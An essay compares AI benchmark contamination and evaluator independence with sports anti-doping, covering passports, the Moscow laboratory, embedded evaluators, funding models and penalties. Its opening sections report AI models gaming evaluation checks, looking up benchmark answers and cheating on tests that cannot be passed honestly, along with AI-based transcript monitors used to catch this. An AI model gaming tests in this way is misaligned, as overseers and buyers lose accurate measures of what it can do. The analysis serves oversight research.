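These rates are low on average, but they differ between models. CAISI found that o4-mini had gamed the checks on 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks, which adds one percentage point to its score, and found no such cases for four other models. One point can change a ranking when the leading models are close. Failed attempts were far more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right.

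Nobody could read all these records by hand, so other AI models did the first reading, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes. Each reviewer model received the complete record of a test, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat with examples. It then rated its confidence that the record contained cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every success in its published figures.

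This process resembles a urine test, in which a careful confirmation follows a broad screen, and in both, the second step can't catch what the first one misses. People checked only the cases that the software flagged, so nobody knows how many it missed, and CAISI therefore presents its rates as minimums. The reviewers also have an advantage over a laboratory, because they can see each command the model ran as well as the final answer.

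Other evaluators have found larger effects. According to CAISI's *Background*, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the web. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of popular tests that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Passing such a test is unusually clear evidence of cheating, but a model might behave differently on a task that can be solved honestly.

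This could have happened without developers planning it. The models found the loopholes themselves, perhaps because similar tricks had earned rewards in training. CAISI recommends that evaluators review the records, close known loopholes, state the rules in the task and agree on which tools each test allows.

### A passport for AI models

A single gap between old and fresh questions is hard to interpret, just as a single blood reading is. A series would tell an auditor more. Each time a developer released a model, an evaluator could run it on an old public benchmark and on a new set of similar questions, written after the model's training data ended. The passport would record the gap between the two scores. Here is an invented example, with 1,000 questions in each test:

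| Release | Old test | Fresh test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Second | 70% | 67% | 3 points |
| Third | 77% | 75% | 2 points |
| Fourth | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

After three releases, the developer's average gap is 2.3 points. Allowing for random error, a range that covers 99% of clean results for the fourth release runs up to about 7 points, so the evaluator would flag a gap of 10. The evaluator would then check whether other developers' gaps had also jumped, which would suggest that the new questions were harder.

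The passport has to track the gap rather than the score, because AI models are supposed to get better. An athlete's haemoglobin should stay roughly level, but a 13-point jump on a benchmark may be genuine progress. Sport has tried something closer to tracking the score. Iljukov, Bermon and Schumacher (2018), in *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control*, describe how testers concentrated on one athlete in a group because of unusual race results, and the blood passport then led to a suspension. The race results were used only to target testing, and a flag in an AI passport should likewise only prompt further checks. The evaluator could then search the training data, if the developer allows it, or test the model on more fresh questions.

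A developer that had gamed the old test from the start would show a steady gap and not be flagged, like an athlete who was already doping at the first blood test. Comparing developers helps here, unless they all gamed the test. The gap also doesn't reveal training on the test task, which raises scores on old and fresh questions alike. To catch that, evaluators could also ask the same questions in an unfamiliar format, since the newer models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lost their lead when the format changed. Finally, three or four releases are a short history, and each may be a very different system from the last, while an athlete has the same body at every test.

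### Do defenders gain over time?

Testers slowly gained on athletes who used EPO. At first they had no test, then they could catch large recent doses, and later they could detect the after-effects of doses that had already left the body. Stored samples add to this advantage. But each improvement took about a decade, and the best estimates of how common blood doping is barely changed after athletics adopted the biological passport, although the remaining dopers seem to take less.

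The same could happen with benchmarks. If auditors can reliably find gaps of ten points but not gaps of two, careful developers that cheat will keep the gap to two. Buyers could tolerate this if they treated small leads as ties, but two points may still be enough for a developer to announce first place.

AI auditors benefit less clearly from time than anti-doping laboratories do. Human physiology doesn't change, so a laboratory can spend ten years improving one test for one drug. A detector that works on this year's AI models may fail on next year's, as seems to have happened with reasoning models, and by then the benchmark it protects may be too easy. But auditors can write questions that no developer has seen, a defence sport never had. They can also read test records with stronger AI models as these become available. This works best where developers share the records. Most contamination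 begins in the training data, and there outside auditors still rely on indirect evidence, as sport did when it measured haematocrit before it had a test for EPO.

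## Who pays and controls the testers: the Moscow laboratory and AI evaluators

A laboratory can have an excellent test and still report a false result. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, helped discover some of the long-lasting steroid traces later used to catch many athletes in the London retests. At the same time, he was helping Russian athletes dope. He dissolved three steroids in alcohol, whisky for men and vermouth for women, to make a cocktail that was hard to detect after a few days.

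His laboratory also hid positive results. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that when a first screen found a drug, the laboratory told the sports ministry, and a deputy minister decided what to do. If he wanted to protect the athlete, the laboratory reported a negative. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it between 2011 and 2015. That figure includes athletes who were never proven to have doped, and in 2017 WADA accepted the closure of 95 of the first 96 individual cases because the evidence was too thin.

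Foreign specialists worked in the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, which made it harder to falsify results there, so staff swapped the samples instead. At night they passed bottles of urine through a hole in the wall, and officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles in a nearby building. Staff then replaced the urine with clean urine that the same athlete had supplied months earlier, adding salt or water to match the original readings. Investigators later found scratches inside the lids and salt levels that no healthy person could produce. Retesting the stored samples with better methods could not have detected the drugs, because staff had replaced the urine that contained them.

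### What the audits missed

Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to WADA about doping in 2010. WADA had little power to investigate then, and one of its staff eventually put him in touch with Hajo Seppelt, a reporter for the German broadcaster ARD. Stepanov's wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner, had secretly recorded coaches and other athletes. ARD broadcast their story in December 2014, and a WADA commission confirmed much of it in November 2015. Rodchenkov then left for the United States and described the Sochi operation to the *New York Times* in May 2016.

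WADA had been checking the Moscow laboratory all along, mainly by sending it samples with known contents. This tested whether the chemists could detect a drug, but not whether they would report one in a Russian athlete's sample. In 2013 WADA threatened to suspend the laboratory over unreliable results, then let it keep its accreditation on condition that it improved. WADA's observers praised the testing at the 2014 Sochi Olympics. In December 2014, shortly before WADA inspectors arrived, the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had 1,417 samples destroyed, although WADA had asked him to keep them.

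When WADA obtained the laboratory's computer data in January 2019, it found that somebody had deleted evidence and planted false messages. WADA could detect the tampering because a whistleblower had given it an earlier copy of the data in 2017.

AI evaluators, too, could pass a competence check, perhaps by finding a fault planted in a model, and still omit a real fault from a report on a company they depend on.

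### WADA's rules for host countries, and its unpaid bill

In September 2026 WADA's executive committee approved a rule against one such conflict of interest. From January 2027, the host country's anti-doping agency may not plan the tests or choose which athletes to test at the Olympic and Paralympic Games. Testers from the host country may not test its athletes unless there is no feasible alternative. Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026) reports that WADA left the international federations to decide whether to adopt the same restrictions at their own events.

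The plan was originally broader. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) reports that in June a working group recommended making independent testing mandatory at other major events and keeping host agencies from handling results. Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) describes a July draft that still covered world championships in Olympic sports. WADA's director general acknowledged complaints about cost and logistics. The Olympics already had independent testing by then, so the binding part of the rule changes little. It also wouldn't have prevented the fraud at Sochi, which happened after the athletes had given their samples.

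The United States opposed the rule, which will apply to the 2028 Games in Los Angeles. It had no vote because it had lost its seat on the committee after failing to pay its 2024 contribution. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that the country owes $11.4 million for 2024 to 2026. Washington is protesting WADA's handling of 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for a banned heart drug in January 2021 and still competed at the Tokyo Olympics. WADA had accepted China's explanation that the drug came from a contaminated hotel kitchen. Congress has set aside $3.7 million for WADA but will release it only after outside auditors review the agency.

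The missing money averages $3.8 million a year, about 7% of WADA's $56.3 million budget for 2027. WADA's chief operating officer told the board that some research funding planned for 2026 was already gone, and the agency's risk committee now considers its finances its biggest risk. An audit is reasonable to ask for, and Russia hasn't paid either. But a regulator that depends on voluntary payments has to worry about offending any large contributor, whether or not the complaint is fair.

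### Why an organiser may prefer not to look

Russian officials wanted medals, which gave them a reason to avoid finding dopers. In *Nobody's Innocent* (2014), the manuscript of their 2016 paper, Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp argue that an organiser with no favourite athlete can have a reason too. They start from the inspection game, in which athletes decide whether to dope and organisers decide whether to pay for serious tests. They then add customers (spectators, sponsors and broadcasters), who can withdraw their support.

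The table gives their example. The first number in each pair is the athletes' payoff and the second is the organisers'. A scandal means that a test has caught a doped athlete.

| Athletes, organisers | Customers always stay | Customers leave after a scandal | Customers leave after a scandal or if nobody tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dope, test | 2, 8 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Dope, don't test | 7, 5 | 7, 5 | 6, 1 |
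| Stay clean, test | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Stay clean, don't test | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 4, 3 |

If customers always stay, no fixed pair of choices is stable. Organisers want to test athletes who dope but would rather not pay to test clean ones, while athletes want to dope unless they are tested. In equilibrium both sides therefore choose at random. If athletes dope with probability p, organisers get 8p + 6(1 − p) from testing and 5p + 7(1 − p) from not testing. These payoffs must be equal in equilibrium, so athletes dope 25% of the time. The same calculation with the athletes' payoffs shows that organisers also test 25% of the time.

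Now suppose that customers leave after a scandal. Catching a doped athlete is then worth 4 to the organisers instead of 8, while their other payoffs stay the same. They get 5 by leaving a doped athlete alone, so they are better off not testing, whatever athletes do. Athletes know this, and they all dope. Both sides end up worse off (7 for athletes and 5 for organisers) than if athletes had stayed clean and organisers had tested them (8 and 6).

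The customers in this version naively assume that no scandal means no problem. Buechel and colleagues also modeled customers who work out what the lack of a scandal probably means. Athletes then dope about 59% of the time, compared with 100% when customers are naive and 25% in the game where customers never leave. Test errors don't change the result for naive customers as long as the tests are right more than half the time.

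Publishing how much testing took place makes a clean outcome possible. If customers also leave when nobody has tested, as in the last column, organisers do better by testing, whether or not athletes dope, and tested athletes stay clean. In the example, it is enough if customers leave an untested sport with a probability of at least 25%. But if they keep watching untested events, everybody dopes as before, and both outcomes are stable. Fans who enjoy the show and have seen no scandal have little reason to switch off, so the threat to leave is hard to believe. The paper therefore suggests an independent rating of each sport's testing, but concedes that it would work only if customers cared about it.

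The model leaves out people like Stepanov and Seppelt. Suppose journalists expose some of the doping that organisers ignore, and customers then leave. In the paper's numbers, an untested doping sport that loses its customers is worth 1 to the organisers. If journalists expose more than a quarter of such cases, ignoring a doped athlete is worth less than 4 on average, and organisers again have some reason to test. If journalists expose half, athletes dope half the time. The payoffs are invented, so the percentages mean little by themselves, but they illustrate how outside exposure can help even when it misses many cases.

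AI developers are in a more awkward position than sports organisers because they do much of their own safety testing. A developer that tests thoroughly for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds may get worse headlines than a rival that barely tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that such media backlash could lead developers to obscure safety information and outside assessors to soften their criticism. Customers and regulators would do better to ask how much testing each developer did, and to treat a developer that reports no tests as worse than one that reports a fault and fixes it.

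### FrontierMath: when the sponsor has the questions

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. On the day of the announcement, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, added a note to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the work.

Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch, and that it hadn't consistently told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

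When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test. This score isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its verbal promise not to train on the problems, because the released o3 was a different version from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have used much more computing power in its own test, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But even without training on the problems, a developer that has them can use them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's rivals didn't have access to the problems, and for the first weeks readers of the paper didn't know that any developer did.

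Epoch AI was competent and honest, and a benchmark that needs dozens of expert mathematicians is expensive. It could have avoided most of the trouble by naming the sponsor from the start and withholding a large share of the questions from the sponsor.

### Can anyone trust a secret exam?

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret protects it from contamination, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, warns that some operators sell access or advice to the companies they rank, as LMArena does with private evaluations. Such an operator could favour a client by choosing topics the client's model is good at, without changing any scores.

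They propose separating a benchmark's content from its design. The operator would keep the questions, answers and scoring thresholds secret, but publish what the test is supposed to measure, how it chose the questions and what evidence it has that the scores are valid. The SAT, the American university entrance exam, already works roughly this way. Its owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards institute, NIST, has long tested face recognition software on images that the vendors never see.

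This is a good compromise for schools, but AI exam questions leak more easily. A pupil forgets most of the questions, while a developer that runs the model on its own computers receives every question in full and could keep a copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that this is why the organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested o3 on a "semi-private" set instead of their fully held-out one.

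Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator wants to know which version of the model it is testing, what was in the training data and how the model behaves without safeguards. The developer has a commercial interest in hiding all of this. The evaluator also wants to hide its questions and sometimes its methods. Most research on outside access has focused on protecting the developer.

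### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff are now based at the company and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

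OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four have published detailed terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
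|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can ask to cut confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can ask to cut non-public information |
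| Other limits | No company veto | Staff conversations need confirmation before use | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI can ask all four evaluators to delay publication.

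The word "embedded" covers very different arrangements. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four teams seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

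That last restriction looks especially unfortunate after Moscow, where an insider revealed what the inspectors had missed. An employee with something serious to report is unlikely to want the company told first. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

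METR's position at Anthropic is better than the Moscow laboratory's was, though Anthropic can still end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR is small, shares a building with some staff of AI companies, and has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

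The arrangement is more of a check than Gyges concludes, although Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. METR has already published things that Anthropic had not. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

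### Redaction and the replies to it

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it keeps some safety information secret because it would help criminals, and some, such as how much computing a training run used, because it is commercially sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues add that knowing the details of safeguards helps people get around them.

The first reason is hard to dispute when a report contains a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon. Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside, because the most sensitive evidence is often also the most important. In November METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and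 the uncomfortable conclusion was still published, but readers have to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports it.

Evaluators can limit the damage from redaction in several ways. An evaluator that has read the full document can say whether the cuts were reasonable. METR did something like this with Anthropic's February risk report, having seen five passages that the public version left out. Apollo's agreement rules out cuts made only because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a cut affects its conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its work. Readers then learn how much testing took place, which is what customers need to know in the Buechel model.

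Transluce will also give its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers, but it still belongs to the organisation under review. A regulator would be a better recipient, especially for results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish anything about those models, so if it finds a serious fault in one, the public may never hear of it.

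Delays in publishing results are easier to defend if they are short and have a fixed end. Security researchers often give a company some weeks to repair a software flaw before they disclose it. But a model may be sold for only six months, and a two-month delay would hide a bad result for a third of that time. A fair rule might let the evaluator announce immediately that it has found a serious problem and publish the details later.

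### Proposals for independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, as well as testing its models. They define four levels of assurance to show how deep an audit went. These range from level 1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to level 4, where the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Level 2 gives the auditor more access and relies less on the company's claims. They recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Nobody yet knows how to carry out levels 3 and 4.

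The paper also proposes safeguards taken from financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs with companies they had audited. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably gain business from these proposals, but the safeguards would restrict those organisations too.

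The levels could serve as the rating that Buechel and colleagues suggested for sport. A hospital could refuse to buy from any developer below the second level, much as a sponsor could refuse to support a sport that doesn't test. The proposal recommends that government buyers do the same.

### Three ways to pay

Most AI evaluators rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. The largest known deal is between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its models from inside, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet.

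A fee from the developer is quick to arrange and can grow with the work, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer's contract would pay an evaluator another $20 million over the next four years, and a harsh report would cut the evaluator's chance of keeping it from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator $6 million in expected fees. If a softened report had a 10% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the evaluator more than $60 million, or 12 years of fees at the same rate, to outweigh that loss.

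With a pooled levy, all developers pay into a fund and an independent body assigns the evaluators, so a harsh report doesn't affect the evaluator's income. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of sales would raise $100 million a year, slightly more than the £66 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the annual funding of Britain's AI Security Institute. The scheme is vulnerable to whoever controls the fund. If the developers choose its board, they could jointly cut funding to an evaluator they find troublesome, just as each could alone when paying evaluators directly.

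Good evidence for pooling comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 polluting plants. Ordinarily each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. In the treatment group, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them at random, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so the change in payment may not be the only cause of these improvements. It is also far easier to measure pollution than to measure whether a model would sabotage research.

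One advantage of state funding is that a state can also compel access. Evaluators can depend on a developer for access even when it doesn't pay them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides what they may see. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator that wants to test the next model has reason to stay on good terms with its developer. A legal right to test would remove that pressure, but a levy or a donation does not.

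The Moscow laboratory was a state laboratory. A government that regards its leading AI company as a national asset may likewise not want its own testers to find much wrong with the company's models. A government can also cut off testers' funding in a budget dispute, as has happened to WADA. As a precaution similar to WADA's host-country rule, foreign institutes could test a country's models alongside its own institute. Britain's institute already tests American models, but a similar arrangement between the United States and China would be much harder because of export controls, data laws and mutual suspicion.

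Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. This gives insurers a good reason to assess ordinary accidents accurately, but their loss is capped at the policy limit even when a catastrophe does far more harm. The paper recommends no single model and calls for more research. Whichever model regulators choose, they could add repeat inspections like those in Gujarat at modest cost. If a second team redid one audit in ten without warning the first, evaluators could no longer count on a lenient report going unnoticed. The second team would also check real results as well as competence, unlike WADA's routine checks in Moscow.

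## Penalties: disqualification, bans and fines

Independent testers can show that a developer gamed an evaluation, but someone still has to decide the penalty. Sport has many penalties, and economists have studied which of them would change competitors' behavior.

### What an athlete can lose

Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's Code, an athlete who dopes loses the result and the prize, and can be banned for up to four years for a first offence. The athlete normally also loses any later results up to the start of the ban. Aggravating circumstances can add up to two years to the ban, and a third offence normally leads to a life ban. A banned athlete can't switch to another sport or become a coach during the ban. An athlete who knowingly works with a banned coach also commits a violation.

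Money plays a small part in anti-doping penalties. An agency may fine an athlete only if it has already imposed the longest ban available, and it has no duty to collect forfeited prize money. If it does recover the money, it must take reasonable steps to pass it on to the athletes who should have won it.

Sports bodies can also exclude whole federations. The world athletics federation suspended the Russian federation from November 2015 until March 2023. In 2017 the weightlifting federation suspended nine countries for a year because retests of samples from the Beijing and London Olympics had caught at least three lifters from each. Such bans are unfair to clean athletes from those countries, but they also penalise officials who organise doping and would lose nothing if a single athlete were banned. Oxera's *Unsportsmanlike conduct* (2018) argues that penalties must address the incentives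 of institutions as well as individuals, and that they deter best when authorities set them consistently.

### Heavier penalties for winners

Large penalties can also deter honest competitors from entering, because tests sometimes produce false positives. Berentsen shows that this risk limits how large a flat fine can be, and that a fine based on finishing position can avoid the problem.

Suppose a favourite wins 80% of clean contests, but an underdog who dopes alone wins 90%. Doping costs a tenth of the prize. The test flags 20% of doped athletes and 10% of clean ones, and the organiser disqualifies and fines everyone it flags. A flat fine would have to be about 3.8 times the prize to deter the underdog from doping. But if the fine were more than about 2.5 times the prize, a clean underdog would expect to lose money by competing and would not enter, so no flat fine in this example can both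 deter doping and keep the underdog in the contest.

If the organiser fines only athletes who finish first, a fine of 2.4 times the prize is enough, and both athletes still gain by entering. This is because a doped underdog usually wins and is fined if caught, while a clean underdog usually finishes second and so is rarely fined after a false positive.

| Who pays the fine | Clean underdog's expected payment | Doped underdog's expected payment |
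|---|---|---|
| Anyone flagged | 10% of the fine | 20% of the fine |
| Only a flagged winner | 2% of the fine | 18% of the fine |

Berentsen also finds that fewer tests are needed when fines depend on rank. Suppose a test flags 50% of doped athletes and 5% of clean ones. With a flat fine equal to the prize, the organiser has to test each athlete about 65% of the time to deter doping. If winners who test positive pay five times the prize and losers pay nothing, testing 22% of the time is enough. A clean underdog's expected fine per test stays the same.

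Most of that saving comes from the larger fine on winners. A flat fine of five times the prize would need about as few tests, but it would cost clean underdogs five times as much in mistaken fines. If the law caps the fine, exempting losers reduces the number of tests needed only when the test is inaccurate enough or the drug is strong enough. In this example, the false-positive rate would have to be at least an eighth of the detection rate.

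Contamination detectors make many mistakes, so a benchmark organiser has good reason to save its closest checks and heaviest penalties for the top-ranked models. Safety evaluations have no winner, because a developer only needs to score below the danger threshold. The penalty in these evaluations could instead depend on what the developer earned from the model. O'Sullivan finds that sanctions set at the same proportion of each prize can always produce an equilibrium without doping.

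### Why a bigger fine may change nothing

Kirstein (2009) argues in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* that a bigger fine may not increase deterrence, because the enforcer also responds to the fine. The usual deterrence calculation assumes that the chance of getting caught stays the same.

Suppose gaming earns a developer $10 million and the penalty is $40 million. A check costs the evaluator $5 million, and undetected gaming does $50 million of harm, which the evaluator wants to prevent. As in the inspection game between athletes and organisers, no fixed pair of choices is stable, so both choose at random in equilibrium:

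- The evaluator checks 25% of the time (10/40), which makes gaming and honesty equally profitable.
- The developer games 10% of the time (5/50), which makes a check just worth its cost.

If the penalty doubles to $80 million, the evaluator saves money by checking only 12.5% of the time, but the developer still games 10% of the time. Halving the cost of a check would halve the gaming.

Kirstein gets a similar result when tests are free but unreliable. An evaluator that believes nearly all developers are honest will dismiss most positive results as errors, so developers can game safely. Suppose a test flags 60% of gamed scores and 5% of honest ones, and the evaluator minds a wrongful punishment three times as much as it values a correct one. In the best of the model's three equilibria, the evaluator punishes some positives and no negatives, and 80% of developers are honest. In a harsher equilibrium,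 it punishes every positive and some negatives, and only 12% are honest because honesty does too little to protect them from punishment. In the worst equilibrium, it punishes everyone and nobody is honest. The size of the fine doesn't affect these figures. Cutting false positives from 5% to 1% would raise the share of honest developers in the best equilibrium from 80% to 95%.

The published version, *Doping, the inspection game, and bayesian enforcement* (2014), still concludes that more punishment would not increase compliance. But this result assumes that the enforcer has not committed in advance to a testing rate and a penalty. If it has, a larger fine does deter, as Kirstein acknowledges. The anti-doping Code provides some of this commitment by prescribing bans, and the testing standard adds to it by setting a minimum number of planned tests for top athletes. An AI evaluator could similarly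 publish the share of models it will check and let outsiders verify that it checked that share.

Evidence from sport is limited. Athletics introduced four-year bans for serious offences in 2015, and Social Science Space's *How Do Regulations Affect Athletes’ Doping Decisions?* (2014) reports that the journalist David Epstein expected athletes to keep doping anyway. Baudouin and Szymanski studied the number of tests instead and found signs that more testing deters doping in athletics and wrestling, though they had to infer this from Olympic performances.

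### Penalties that drive competitors away

A penalty that is too small to stop gaming can still make competing less worthwhile. *May Increasing Doping Sanctions Discourage Entry to the Competition?* extends the doping game by having athletes first decide whether to compete.

Suppose four equally good developers compete for a market worth $120 million, and each must spend $20 million to enter. One developer wins the whole market, and a developer that games the evaluation always beats an honest one. The table shows what happens if all four enter.

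| Expected penalty for gaming | What the developers do | Expected profit each, before the $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | All game | $25 million |
| $15 million | All game | $15 million |
| $60 million | Each games with a 38% chance | $7 million |
| $90 million or more | None game | $30 million |

At an expected penalty of $5 million, all four developers can cover their costs. At $15 million they can't, so one stays out and the other three keep gaming, with an expected $25 million each. The market can't support all four at any expected penalty between $10 million and about $79 million. Above that range, gaming is rare enough that all four can break even again.

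In other models, too, half-measures can backfire. *Cheating in contests* (2016) finds that stricter regulation can increase doping when drugs are a substitute for training. *The Undesirable Consequences of Doping Regulations* (Music, 2020) finds that stricter regulation can raise doped athletes' profits, presumably because when rivals all dope less, they save money and their chances of winning stay the same.

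AI developers can withdraw more easily than athletes, because a developer can leave a public ranking and still sell its model, while an athlete who leaves elite sport gives up their career. An organiser that introduces modest fines might therefore lose entrants before it reduces cheating, unless customers insist on seeing a ranked score.

### Baidu's year out of ImageNet

AI researchers imposed a ban of their own in 2015. ImageNet ran an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, and teams could try their systems on its test images through a server. ImageNet kept the answers secret and told users to make no more than two submissions a week.

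A team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, according to ImageNet (2015). The submission limit would have allowed about 48 in that period. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March. Zbigatron's *The Baidu and ImageNet Controversy* recounts that the team then announced an error rate of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.82%.

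Luck alone probably explains little of that lead. With 100,000 test images, the random error in one score is about 0.07 percentage points. If all the submissions were equally good and their errors independent, the best score out of 200 would overstate a system's accuracy by about 0.18 points, and the best out of 48 by about 0.15. These figures would be smaller if the systems were nearly identical. But the organisers also pointed out that a team with extra submissions can use the test results to decide what to develop next, and this may have helped more than luck.

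The organisers noticed the submissions on 14 May and contacted the team three days later. On 22 May they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. They were concerned that new Baidu systems might build on the improper results. The team apologised and, according to dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, replaced its online paper with an empty version.

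Baidu's response was harsher. In a letter to staff, Baidu (2015) announced that it had dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, for directing junior engineers to exceed the limit. Some of the engineers had heard rumours that other organisations used multiple accounts and thought this made it acceptable. Expectations about rivals had influenced them, as they did the Gaperon team. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reports that the company also introduced training and a scientific advisory panel.

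Wu later denied breaking any rule. According to Zbigatron, Wu argued that the limit applied to each person, so a team of five could submit ten times a week. But Wu admitted going over ten on two occasions, and a per-person limit would not explain why five people needed 30 accounts.

ImageNet enforced its rule quickly because it had a numerical limit on submissions and a record of each one. When Meta entered Llama 4, LMArena had no limit on private versions and no clear rule against swapping models. The ImageNet ban covered all of Baidu, like the exclusion of a whole sports federation, although the company's inquiry found that its other image-recognition teams had no connection with the work.

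The Conversation's *AI ‘cheating’ scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* argued at the time that machine learning is not a sport. The difference matters for penalties because disqualification leaves a sprinter with little to sell, whereas Baidu still had a system that recognised pictures well.

### What a developer can lose now

| Possible loss | Who can impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
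| Place on a leaderboard | The organiser | The developer can advertise other scores |
| Published score | The benchmark's owner | Launch publicity has already had its effect |
| Contract | A customer | The customer may depend on the model |
| Market access | The European Commission | Innocent users lose the model too |
| Money | Regulators and courts | They usually have to prove fault or a false statement |

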